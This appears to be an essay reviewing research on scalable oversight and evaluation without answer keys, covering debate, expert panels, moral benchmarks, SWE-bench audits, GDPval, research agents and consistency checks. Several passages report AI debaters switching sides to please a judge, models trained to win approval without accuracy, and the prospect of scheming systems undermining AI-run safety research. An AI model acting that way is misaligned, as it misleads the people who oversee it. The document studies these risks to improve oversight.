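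Rahman and colleagues assume that an ideal judge, whether skeptical or mainstream, would accept what the scientific literature shows. This is reasonable for a claim about masks and aerosols, where disagreement is a reason to suspect ignorance or bias. But the test of bias was mild, because the skeptical judges were only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream ones before any session. Judges' general beliefs about the pandemic hardly predicted their accuracy on specific claims. The two groups might have disagreed much more about whether governments should have required masks, but the study excluded such questions by requiring that sources could verify each claim.

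In a second study, GPT-4o acted as a judge while imitating the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. It was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom it was imitating, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges. Rahman and colleagues consider such judges promising for oversight, but it is unclear whether they approximate what each person would conclude after thinking more clearly. With personas, the model's verdicts after debate matched the real judges' only 66.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and nobody asked the real judges whether they would accept the model's verdicts on reflection.

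### A panel's standard of neutrality

People may want an answer about politics to be fair as well as factual, and no journal article can supply a label for fairness. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used panels of experts instead. The researchers work with Forum AI, which builds automated evaluators that imitate experts' judgments, and they began with how AI models answer questions about the news.

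The experts came from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia, and a bipartisan advisory board included former politicians and senior policymakers. Senior experts explained in interviews how they would judge the same AI responses, and a small internal group turned their explanations into written standards that other experts then applied. The standards for neutrality depend on the kind of question. If a user asks for an argument for one side, writing it is neutral and refusing is a failure. If a user asks what a government should do, the response has to present the options evenly without steering the user toward one.

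For each standard, two experts who had not helped write it separately labeled the same items. The table shows their agreement on the held-out test items, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Goldfarb and colleagues considered 0.67 the lowest acceptable value.

| What the two experts labeled | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
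|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or journalistic | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Whether a response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Which way a response leans, if it is not neutral | 0.65 | 0.51–0.78 |

Agreement was highest on source type, where the labels are closest to matters of fact, and lowest on political lean, where it fell just short of the target. Each sample had only about 100 to 160 items, so the order of the lower three could easily change.

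These figures show how consistently two people applied the same rules. Experts might have agreed less if each had used their own idea of neutrality, and agreement under shared rules is not evidence that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim to have found the only or best definition, and they say that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines. They also leave open whether a different, equally qualified panel would have produced different labels.

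On a question about what a government should do, the panel labels whether the response handled the question fairly, not the answer itself. Experts are better qualified to judge fairness than to judge the answer, since an editor has more practice than most readers at spotting a slanted account. But the standards also penalize responses that treat weakly and strongly supported claims as equals. Someone has to decide which claims the evidence has settled, and opposing political camps often disagree about that.

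Treating these standards as those of an ideal judge assumes that informed people from different camps would adopt them if they thought about it. The bipartisan board makes this more plausible. But the researchers themselves say the standards closely follow the editorial norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organizations. Readers who distrust those institutions might still reject the standards after careful thought.

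Goldfarb and colleagues justify relying on experts by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy when a field has regular patterns and the expert has learned them through long practice with feedback. Journalists who trust a bad source may later have to publish a correction, but they get no similar feedback when they give too little weight to fairness. The finding therefore supports the panel's judgments about sources better than its judgments about neutrality.

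A similar doubt applies to Goldfarb and colleagues' conclusion that a capable model alone cannot recover expert standards. They compared an AI judge that had the experts' standards with two AI coding agents that had to invent their own. The judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on identifying bad sources, while the agents reached 0.03 and 0.30. But the panel's definition of a bad source included commercial and informal ones, and nobody had told the agents this. Some of the gap may come from the agents not knowing this convention, which a well-informed person who had never met the panel wouldn't know either.

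The panel also has a procedure for what Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", where experts disagree fundamentally without anyone having misread the rules. The panel asks a larger group, and if that group cannot agree either, the majority view becomes the label. A judge who takes the minority view then scores zero, even though that view counts as reasonable under the procedure. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels erase this ambiguity, and plan to mark such cases in future.

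### Labels for right and wrong

Other researchers have used moral judgments directly as gold labels. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that judges everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million examples from existing datasets, including ETHICS, the source of some of MMLU's moral scenarios. Crowdworkers supplied the judgments, which Delphi's training set kept unchanged. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the labels reduce to 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for neutral.

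Jiang and colleagues call these judgments descriptive, meaning that they record what people think is right. Talat and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that training on such data teaches a model the probability *p*(*j* | *s*) that an annotator would give judgment *j* about situation *s*. A model that learned this perfectly would give the same spread of answers as a poll of the annotators. Talat and colleagues argue that nobody could reasonably expect it to do more than mimic that population.

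A poll is the right way to learn a community's norms, as in Irving and Askell's trust game. But if researchers call Delphi's answers correct, they treat the typical crowdworker as an ideal judge, even though nobody gave the crowdworkers the missing facts, extra time or help with their biases.

High agreement with such labels is also weak evidence of the reasons behind a judgment. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* points out that a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, and a deontologist, who holds that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences, would probably agree that killing four people is worse than killing one. They disagree about whether killing the one could ever be acceptable. Matching every label on the comparison would not show which principle a model follows, and the model could still go wrong where the principles diverge.

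*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) replaced crowdworkers with 53 people trained in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates, and had them write criteria for good reasoning instead of labeling verdicts. The benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, such as a consideration that an answer should mention, and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. A language model checks each response against every criterion.

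Chiu and colleagues tested whether the criteria favor one conclusion. One group of experts wrote high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, each arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote equally careful analyses for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of analyses scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant. This fits the view that an ideal judge reasons well and may reach either conclusion.

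However, the weights still reflect the experts' views about how much things matter. An expert who rates loyalty to a friend "critically important" to a dilemma and honesty only "slightly important" has taken a position on it, even if responses are allowed to reach either conclusion. Philosophers know the arguments for giving loyalty more or less weight, but they disagree about which are convincing. One writer and one reviewer decided each set of weights, and more than half of the experts were from the United States.

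A smaller companion set, MoReBench-Theory, avoids some of this difficulty. It has 150 dilemmas with criteria written from within one of five moral theories, such as Kant's ethics or Bentham's utilitarianism. Philosophers can say as experts what a follower of that theory should conclude, much as a lawyer can say what a contract implies. These labels don't indicate which theory an ideal judge would accept.

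Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, question the main set's criteria. Chiu and colleagues had concluded that current models reason poorly about moral questions. Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and checked how much of the experts' lists the models reproduced. Three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' content, but their ordinary written answers scored only 68.2% to 71.9% on the same cases. Zhu and Lazar argue that a good answer follows one line of reasoning and so leaves out many relevant points. In the human test of the benchmark, the experts' own high-quality analyses, at about 500 words each, also fell well short of full marks, which supports this argument.

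They also found that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the experts' lists, even on 100 cases chosen to favor the experts. They judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. A change that large is a good reason not to treat the original scores as a measure of how far the models are from ideal moral reasoning.

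Some of the models' extra points may not be worth making, though. Much of the matching depended on other language models, and a long list of general considerations will overlap with almost any expert's list. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the experts' content. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the moral knowledge the task requires, but the result could also mean that naming considerations is easy. Weighing them is harder, and a list doesn't determine how to do it.

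### Persuasion without a label

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, dropped the gold label. They point out that earlier debate experiments counted a debater as lying if it defended the answer marked wrong, even though it might sincerely believe that answer. When a question has no accepted answer, researchers can still test whether debaters argue better for what they believe.

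Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some opinion questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered each question five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief and discarded every question on which any model changed its answer after rewording, which left 145. The models then debated one another in pairs in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

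Carro and colleagues measured how often the judge picked a debater's side instead of how accurate the judge was. They also calculated Elo ratings, which estimate each debater's strength from its wins and losses. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own beliefs. The researchers take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

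The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. Over repeated sessions on the same question, the judge chose the same side 77.7% to 85.9% of the time, depending on the protocol, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its choices. If the debaters often shared those beliefs, their sincere arguments would often have supported the side the judge already favored. The result is also harder to interpret because, in a separate comparison of single arguments, GPT-5, which did not know what the debaters believed, rated their insincere arguments as clearer and more relevant than their sincere ones.

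Debaters did not always choose sides based on truth or belief. In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge that researchers had written to conflict with the model's beliefs. For example, one model put duty above retribution, and the description was of a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the described judge would like, but rarely switched without a description. The actual judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the person described.

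This design needs no assumption about what an ideal judge would conclude, and that limits what it can show about oversight. A high win rate means that a debater moved this judge, whether by correcting a misunderstanding or by exploiting a prejudice. Wen and colleagues used an answer key to find that the models they trained had won more approval without becoming more accurate, but subjective questions have no answer key. Some biases can be detected without one, for instance if a judge rates the same résumé differently under two names, but removing such a bias doesn't determine how much a judge should care about duty or retribution. A later study from the same research group, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to questions with true and false answers, on technical subjects outside the judges' expertise.

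### When the disagreement remains

Irving and Askell expect some of these disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. They define alignment mainly for one person's values because they consider that hard enough already, and they don't say how to combine the idealized judgments of people who still disagree.

They say that in the meantime an AI system doesn't need to know the answer to every question, as long as it recognizes when the answer depends on something people disagree about. It can then choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or ask people to deliberate further. If a decision might be catastrophic, it can wait and gather more information. They concede that waiting isn't always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. For long-term safety, they think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, because it leaves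 the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

Reporting a disagreement can be more useful than declining to answer. A system advising the two patients could say that the chance of a tumor is 10%, and that the operation makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed tumor is more than nine times as bad as a needless operation. Each patient could then reach their own idealized judgment from the same report. An experimenter could label this answer as correct because it gives the facts and shows which value judgment the choice depends on.

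Further deliberation works less well when one decision binds everyone. While a city council deliberates about whether to build a road, there is no road, which is what one side wanted. In the tumor case, too, waiting is one of the two options in dispute, and a patient can die because of it.

A system that defers also has to distinguish disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Mainstream and skeptical judges disagreed about COVID-19, but evidence can settle how well a cloth mask blocks aerosols, so a system that called that question contested would mislead its users. Goldfarb and colleagues count this as a failure of neutrality, and their panel decides where it applies. Overseers would have to check claims that a question is contested as carefully as any other answer, since a system could avoid an inconvenient conclusion by saying that reasonable people disagree.

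## Open-ended and long-horizon work

A system advising the two tumor patients can give a full answer in a few sentences, and an experimenter can write that answer down in advance. Suppose a hospital instead asks an AI system for a program to schedule its operating rooms. Many programs would work, and nobody could list everything that makes one of them good. Some of what matters will become clear only later, such as whether staff can still change the program in three years.

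An answer key for an open-ended programming task would have to specify one correct program, so a judge who approved a different but equally good one would lose points. Researchers who study such work have instead used automated tests, lists of requirements, comparisons with a professional's work, or an expert's overall verdict. These methods can give different results for the same piece of work.

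### Tests and the people who maintain the code

Disagreement is easiest to measure in software, because researchers can run a program's tests and also ask a developer to read the code. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average and had written tests for their own solutions, which the agent could not see. The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without further work. The table shows how often they found each kind of fault.

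| Fault | 4 attempts that passed the tests | 11 attempts that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests was a fairly good sign that the main function worked but hardly any sign of the other qualities, though four attempts are too few to be sure. The researchers estimated that each passing attempt needed another 26 minutes of human work. They were outsiders comparing the agent's code with the developers' code, so their standards may have differed from the projects'.

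METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects in which a model must fix a reported issue and pass tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into their projects, reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three of the projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The tests had been passed by 265 of the patches.

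METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. An accepted patch is the closest thing this kind of task has to a gold label, yet the maintainers would have merged only about 68% of these 47. METR took this as a measure of how inconsistent such decisions are and divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scored 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 points lower than the tests' scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points lower without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, which is plausible but untested. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

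The maintainers seem to be inconsistent mostly about minor details. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR therefore loosened the criterion and counted any patch rated 80% or higher as a success. The models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests, so strictness about details does not explain the result.

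METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that in 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details and so failed patches that worked. Such tests treat the original developer's solution as the only correct one, even though the task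 is open-ended.

As with Humanity's Last Exam, flawed problems tend to be more common among those a capable model fails, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed, partly because the set includes only issues whose solutions maintainers had merged. Six engineers per problem will find faults that a lighter check misses, but they may also report some that most engineers would not mind.

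METR's maintainers found less evidence of overly strict tests. They reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. But METR counted patches fit to merge, while OpenAI counted patches that worked, and a working patch that fails a narrow test can still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

OpenAI had encouraged other developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it also audited that set and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, because OpenAI uses capability measurements when making deployment decisions.

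An oversight experiment that used these tests as gold labels would penalize a judge for rejecting a patch that passes the tests but that no maintainer would accept. It would also penalize a judge for approving a patch that works but fails a narrow test. The first penalty is reasonable only if the question was whether the code works, and people who commission software usually want more than working code.

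### A list of requirements

Software also begins with a description of what it should do, which no test can check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* adapts the sandwiching design to this work. The users want a website but start with only a vague request, such as a site for sharing recipes. The system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. For each one, the user picks or ranks a few options, or answers that they don't care or don't know. The system carries these preferences forward, revises the remaining questions, and finally has a model write the requirements document.

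The design calls for an expert to judge how well the document matches what the user wanted. In the main experiments, language models filled almost every role.

| Role | Who or what filled it |
|---|---|
| What the user wants | A requirements document that a language model wrote from the features of a real website |
| Non-expert user | DeepSeek-R1, with that document in its instructions |
| Model under supervision | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro |
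| Expert evaluator | Qwen3-235B, using a list of requirements that a language model drew up from the same document |

The alignment score is the share of listed requirements that the finished document meets. The next table gives the average over 37 test cases. The coding tools wrote the document from the request alone. In the free conversation, a model questioned the user without using the tree.

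| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, but by very different margins. The 54% improvement the researchers highlight is Gemini's gain over free conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. Over the coding tool, Gemini's gain is 19% and Claude's is under 4%. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents, and both a model and human judges rated the sites based on the tree higher.

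One hired non-expert used the system on ten cases. The score rose as this person made more decisions, but the researchers report no comparison with another method for the same person. The evidence that the system helps people therefore rests mainly on how well DeepSeek-R1, the simulated user, imitates them. On 272 test exchanges, human annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time, and where they did, the simulated user gave the same answer 67.7% of the time.

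The evaluator has a similar weakness, because neither of the two checks on it compares its scores with an expert's. In the first, three language models scored 80 documents and agreed with one another 87% to 90% of the time, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In the second, human annotators found only 0.5% of the listed requirements unreasonable, but a list of reasonable requirements can still leave out what matters most to the user.

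The gold label can also include things the user never wanted. In one of the hired user's cases, the request was for a tool to monitor how fast a website loads and send alerts. The document earned nothing on two requirements, access for other programs and a command-line tool for technical staff, which were included because the real website behind the test offered both. A non-expert might have no use for either. The score measures how much of an existing product the questions recovered, so a better design that the original company had not thought of would earn no credit.

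Real users also tend to work out what they want while they look at the options, and idealized judgment would come after that learning. This experiment gave the simulated user a complete document to consult, so its intent was fixed beforehand.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. When its only reward was for drawing fewer "don't care" answers, its average score barely moved, from 0.532 to 0.536. Adding rewards from the evaluator raised it to 0.559. User reactions are attractive for training because they are available in ordinary use, but here most of the small gain depended on the list of requirements.

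### Comparison with a professional's work

Graders can compare finished pieces of work without a list of criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation were given the request and any accompanying files, and ranked two or more unlabeled results. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

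To see how far graders agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value *H*, which is 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work, agreement is

1 − |*H*<sub>1</sub> − *H*<sub>2</sub>|,

so opposite preferences count as 0 and a preference against a tie counts as 0.5. The average was 70.8%. OpenAI's automated grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time.

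Those figures are less impressive than they look, because graders can often agree by chance. Two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If each picked the human's work 80% of the time without looking at it, they would agree 68% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work graders could more easily tell apart from a professional's and seldom preferred. The 70.8% also counts ties as half agreement, so it isn't the share of cases in which two professionals picked the same winner.

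Graders may disagree partly because they weigh qualities differently. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. Two competent professionals could rank the same pair differently because one cares more about a calculation and the other about a presentation that a client will see. Patwardhan and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5 to check the layout and accuracy of its work raised its win rate by five percentage points.

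The comparisons were only partly blind. Graders may have recognized some models by their style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The automated grader agreed less with people on work from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. Winning also depends on the quality of the professional's work used for comparison. A model's spreadsheet can beat a professional's and still contain a serious mistake, so a win is weaker evidence than a judgment that the work is good enough to use.

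The requests spelled out the whole task, and the graders saw only one attempt at it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real work, figuring out what the task is often takes effort, and the models they tested did worse with less context.

### A verdict on a whole study

In research, choosing what to do is much of the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this ability by having AI agents work on questions that people had just spent months answering. Two teams had submitted papers on these questions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One team studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other designed a method for detecting when new data differ from the old, for use in models that make predictions from tables of data.

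Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, but withheld the original paper and its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing credits. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
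| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both papers' overall scores were rejections, although the agents did nearly all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. An automated check of whether the code ran and the numbers matched would probably have passed both papers.

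The reviewers objected to what the agents chose to test and what they concluded. After trying a few signals of changed data without success, one agent inferred that no useful signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, and finished with less than half of their model budget used. Both papers also ran to a tenth page when the conference limit was nine, so a program that only counted pages would have reached the same verdict.

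The agents had also obtained AI reviews of their drafts, which pointed out many of the same faults that the human experts found. One criticized the use of hand-picked personality traits, as the human reviewer of that paper did. But the AI reviews listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats instead of changing the design. A checklist that recorded only which faults a reviewer mentioned would score the AI reviews nearly as high as the experts', although the AI reviews were much less useful for deciding what to do next.

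An agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the tool can recognize quality, because a tool that rejected everything would have done the same on two bad papers.

The original authors have unusual strengths as stand-ins for an ideal judge. They knew the subject, had thought about the exact question for months and gave reasons. Ordinary conference reviewers are less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

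It is harder to be sure that the authors were unbiased. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and had coauthored the study. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the material that is public. They also repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and that system failed in similar ways. Because the study covered only two questions and the scores were so low, it is better evidence that these papers were poor than that the authors could reliably judge a borderline one.

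### Reasons, trade-offs and later effects

A judge deciding on such work needs to know why it falls short, which a single label doesn't record. A maintainer can fix formatting in minutes, but a patch that doesn't solve the problem may be worthless. METR therefore asked its maintainers for a yes-or-no decision on each patch, their main reason for any rejection, how close the patch was to acceptable, and how confident they were. The share of patches they accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, an improvement that the merge rate alone doesn't show.

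Whether a fault matters also depends on what the work is for. The two projects in METR's 2025 study have hundreds of contributors, who need documentation and consistent formatting to work on one another's code. A researcher who wants a script for one afternoon needs much less. The same patch could be a sensible choice for the researcher and a bad one for the project, even if both understood the code perfectly. An informed verdict would have to include whose purposes it serves and which faults those people could accept in return for speed or lower cost.

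Other effects appear only once people use the work. In early 2025, METR found in a randomized trial that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower, at a time when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. METR considers the later finding about maintainers a partial explanation, since developers lose time if code that passes the tests still needs repair. Scoring each patch against its tests could not have revealed this lost time. Likewise, a professional grading a sales forecast for GDPval can check its reasoning but not its accuracy, because the sales have not happened yet.

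Expert standards may change with the way people work. METR expects that maintainers may judge code differently as agents write and review more of it. It also considers it possible, though somewhat unlikely, that documentation and tidy code will matter less to agents than to people. A maintainer who rejects a patch today because it would be hard for a person to modify could be right for today's project but wrong for one that agents maintain. A maintainer who knew more about the code would still not know which of these projects to judge it for.

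### Errors that add up across a body of work

Safety research combines these difficulties, because people may have to act on its conclusions before they can find out whether those conclusions are true. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that, even without sabotage by the agents, this research could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

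Crisp tasks are those where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, while fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, for example, though few could define exactly what makes it do so. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Deciding what a research result implies often falls in this group. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, despite having little evidence for it.

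Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, since an error might not come to light until the dangerous system is released. They also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model under test work out that it is being tested.

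Breaking a task into smaller questions, as debate and related protocols do, would help only in part. One such question might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next system is "scheming", that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Existing protocols rely on the assumption that a person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly. Experts could disagree on this one, and misjudging it could invalidate everything that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one, but whether they are in safety research is an open question.

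The answers also have to be combined. The research in this plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how such systems behave. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, which puts the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that nine of them add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%.

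Each of the ten papers could be correct within its scope, and experts could give all ten a favorable label, but it would be a mistake to treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. A label on one paper doesn't record how it relates to the others, so an informed judge would have to know what the papers have in common. Some connections are visible, such as a shared method. Others could come from agents with the same training or reviewers with the same bias, and a group of papers can be related even when no two of them seem to be. Debate was designed for claims that follow logically from one another, so it offers no ready way to weigh uncertain evidence that is connected in these ways.

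To study such tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using known answers, either through sandwiching, with a specialist's evaluation as ground truth, or through finished research that is too recent for a model to have learned about in training. These substitutes are practical, but they differ importantly from the real problem. Work that specialists can evaluate reliably is not hard for them to supervise, and a finished study with a settled result has already been through some of the correction that new safety research would lack.

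They propose testing the combining step more directly by having agents predict groups of related events. An agent that treated these events as independent would be overconfident about how they turn out together, and researchers could see this once the events had happened.

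## Testing oversight without an answer key

Researchers can score predictions after the events happen, but overseers often have to decide much sooner, and no event will settle a question such as whom to hire. Planting errors or measuring the agent score difference wouldn't help, because both require the experimenter to know the right answer beforehand. But an experimenter who doesn't know the answer may still know, for example, that two verdicts can't both be right or that a certain fact shouldn't affect the answer.

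### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed asking an AI system several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A model that gives only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right probability for either event. The check doesn't reveal which of the two forecasts is wrong.

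Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Even a beginner can understand that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling left does not change who should win. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When the researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Deliberately searching for bad cases found up to nine times more large discrepancies than random sampling.

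Language models were much less consistent at forecasting. The table shows how often they broke each of four rules badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, this means the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Model | Negation | Rewording | Order over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
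| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too | 2.9% | 17.3% | not tested | 68.6% |

The order-over-time check covers quantities that can only move one way, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Bayes' rule connects the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question nearly eliminated its negation errors but didn't improve its results on the other rules. Fluri and colleagues took this as a small piece of evidence that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

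Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten checks and measured all of them in the same unit. They treated a model's probabilities as prices at which it would accept bets, and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning whatever happened. If the model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *r*, the guaranteed profit is

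−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

This measure is zero when *p* and *r* add up to 1 and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues counted values of 0.01 or more as violations. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

Simple consistency checks may become less useful as models improve. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested did very well on two of them, one of which requires a model to forecast that bitcoin is no more likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000. Progress can also be uneven. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning cut a forecasting model's consistency violations by 75% on questions of the form "A and B" but raised them by 46% on negation.

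These checks require only the assumption that an idealized judge's answers would be logically consistent, which is hard to dispute. An experimenter could therefore apply them to an oversight protocol. Suppose judges put the chance that a drug will pass its trial at 70% on average after a debate, and other judges, after a debate about whether it will fail, put the chance of failure at 60%. The protocol seems to favor whichever answer is "yes", and the experimenter can learn this before the trial ends.

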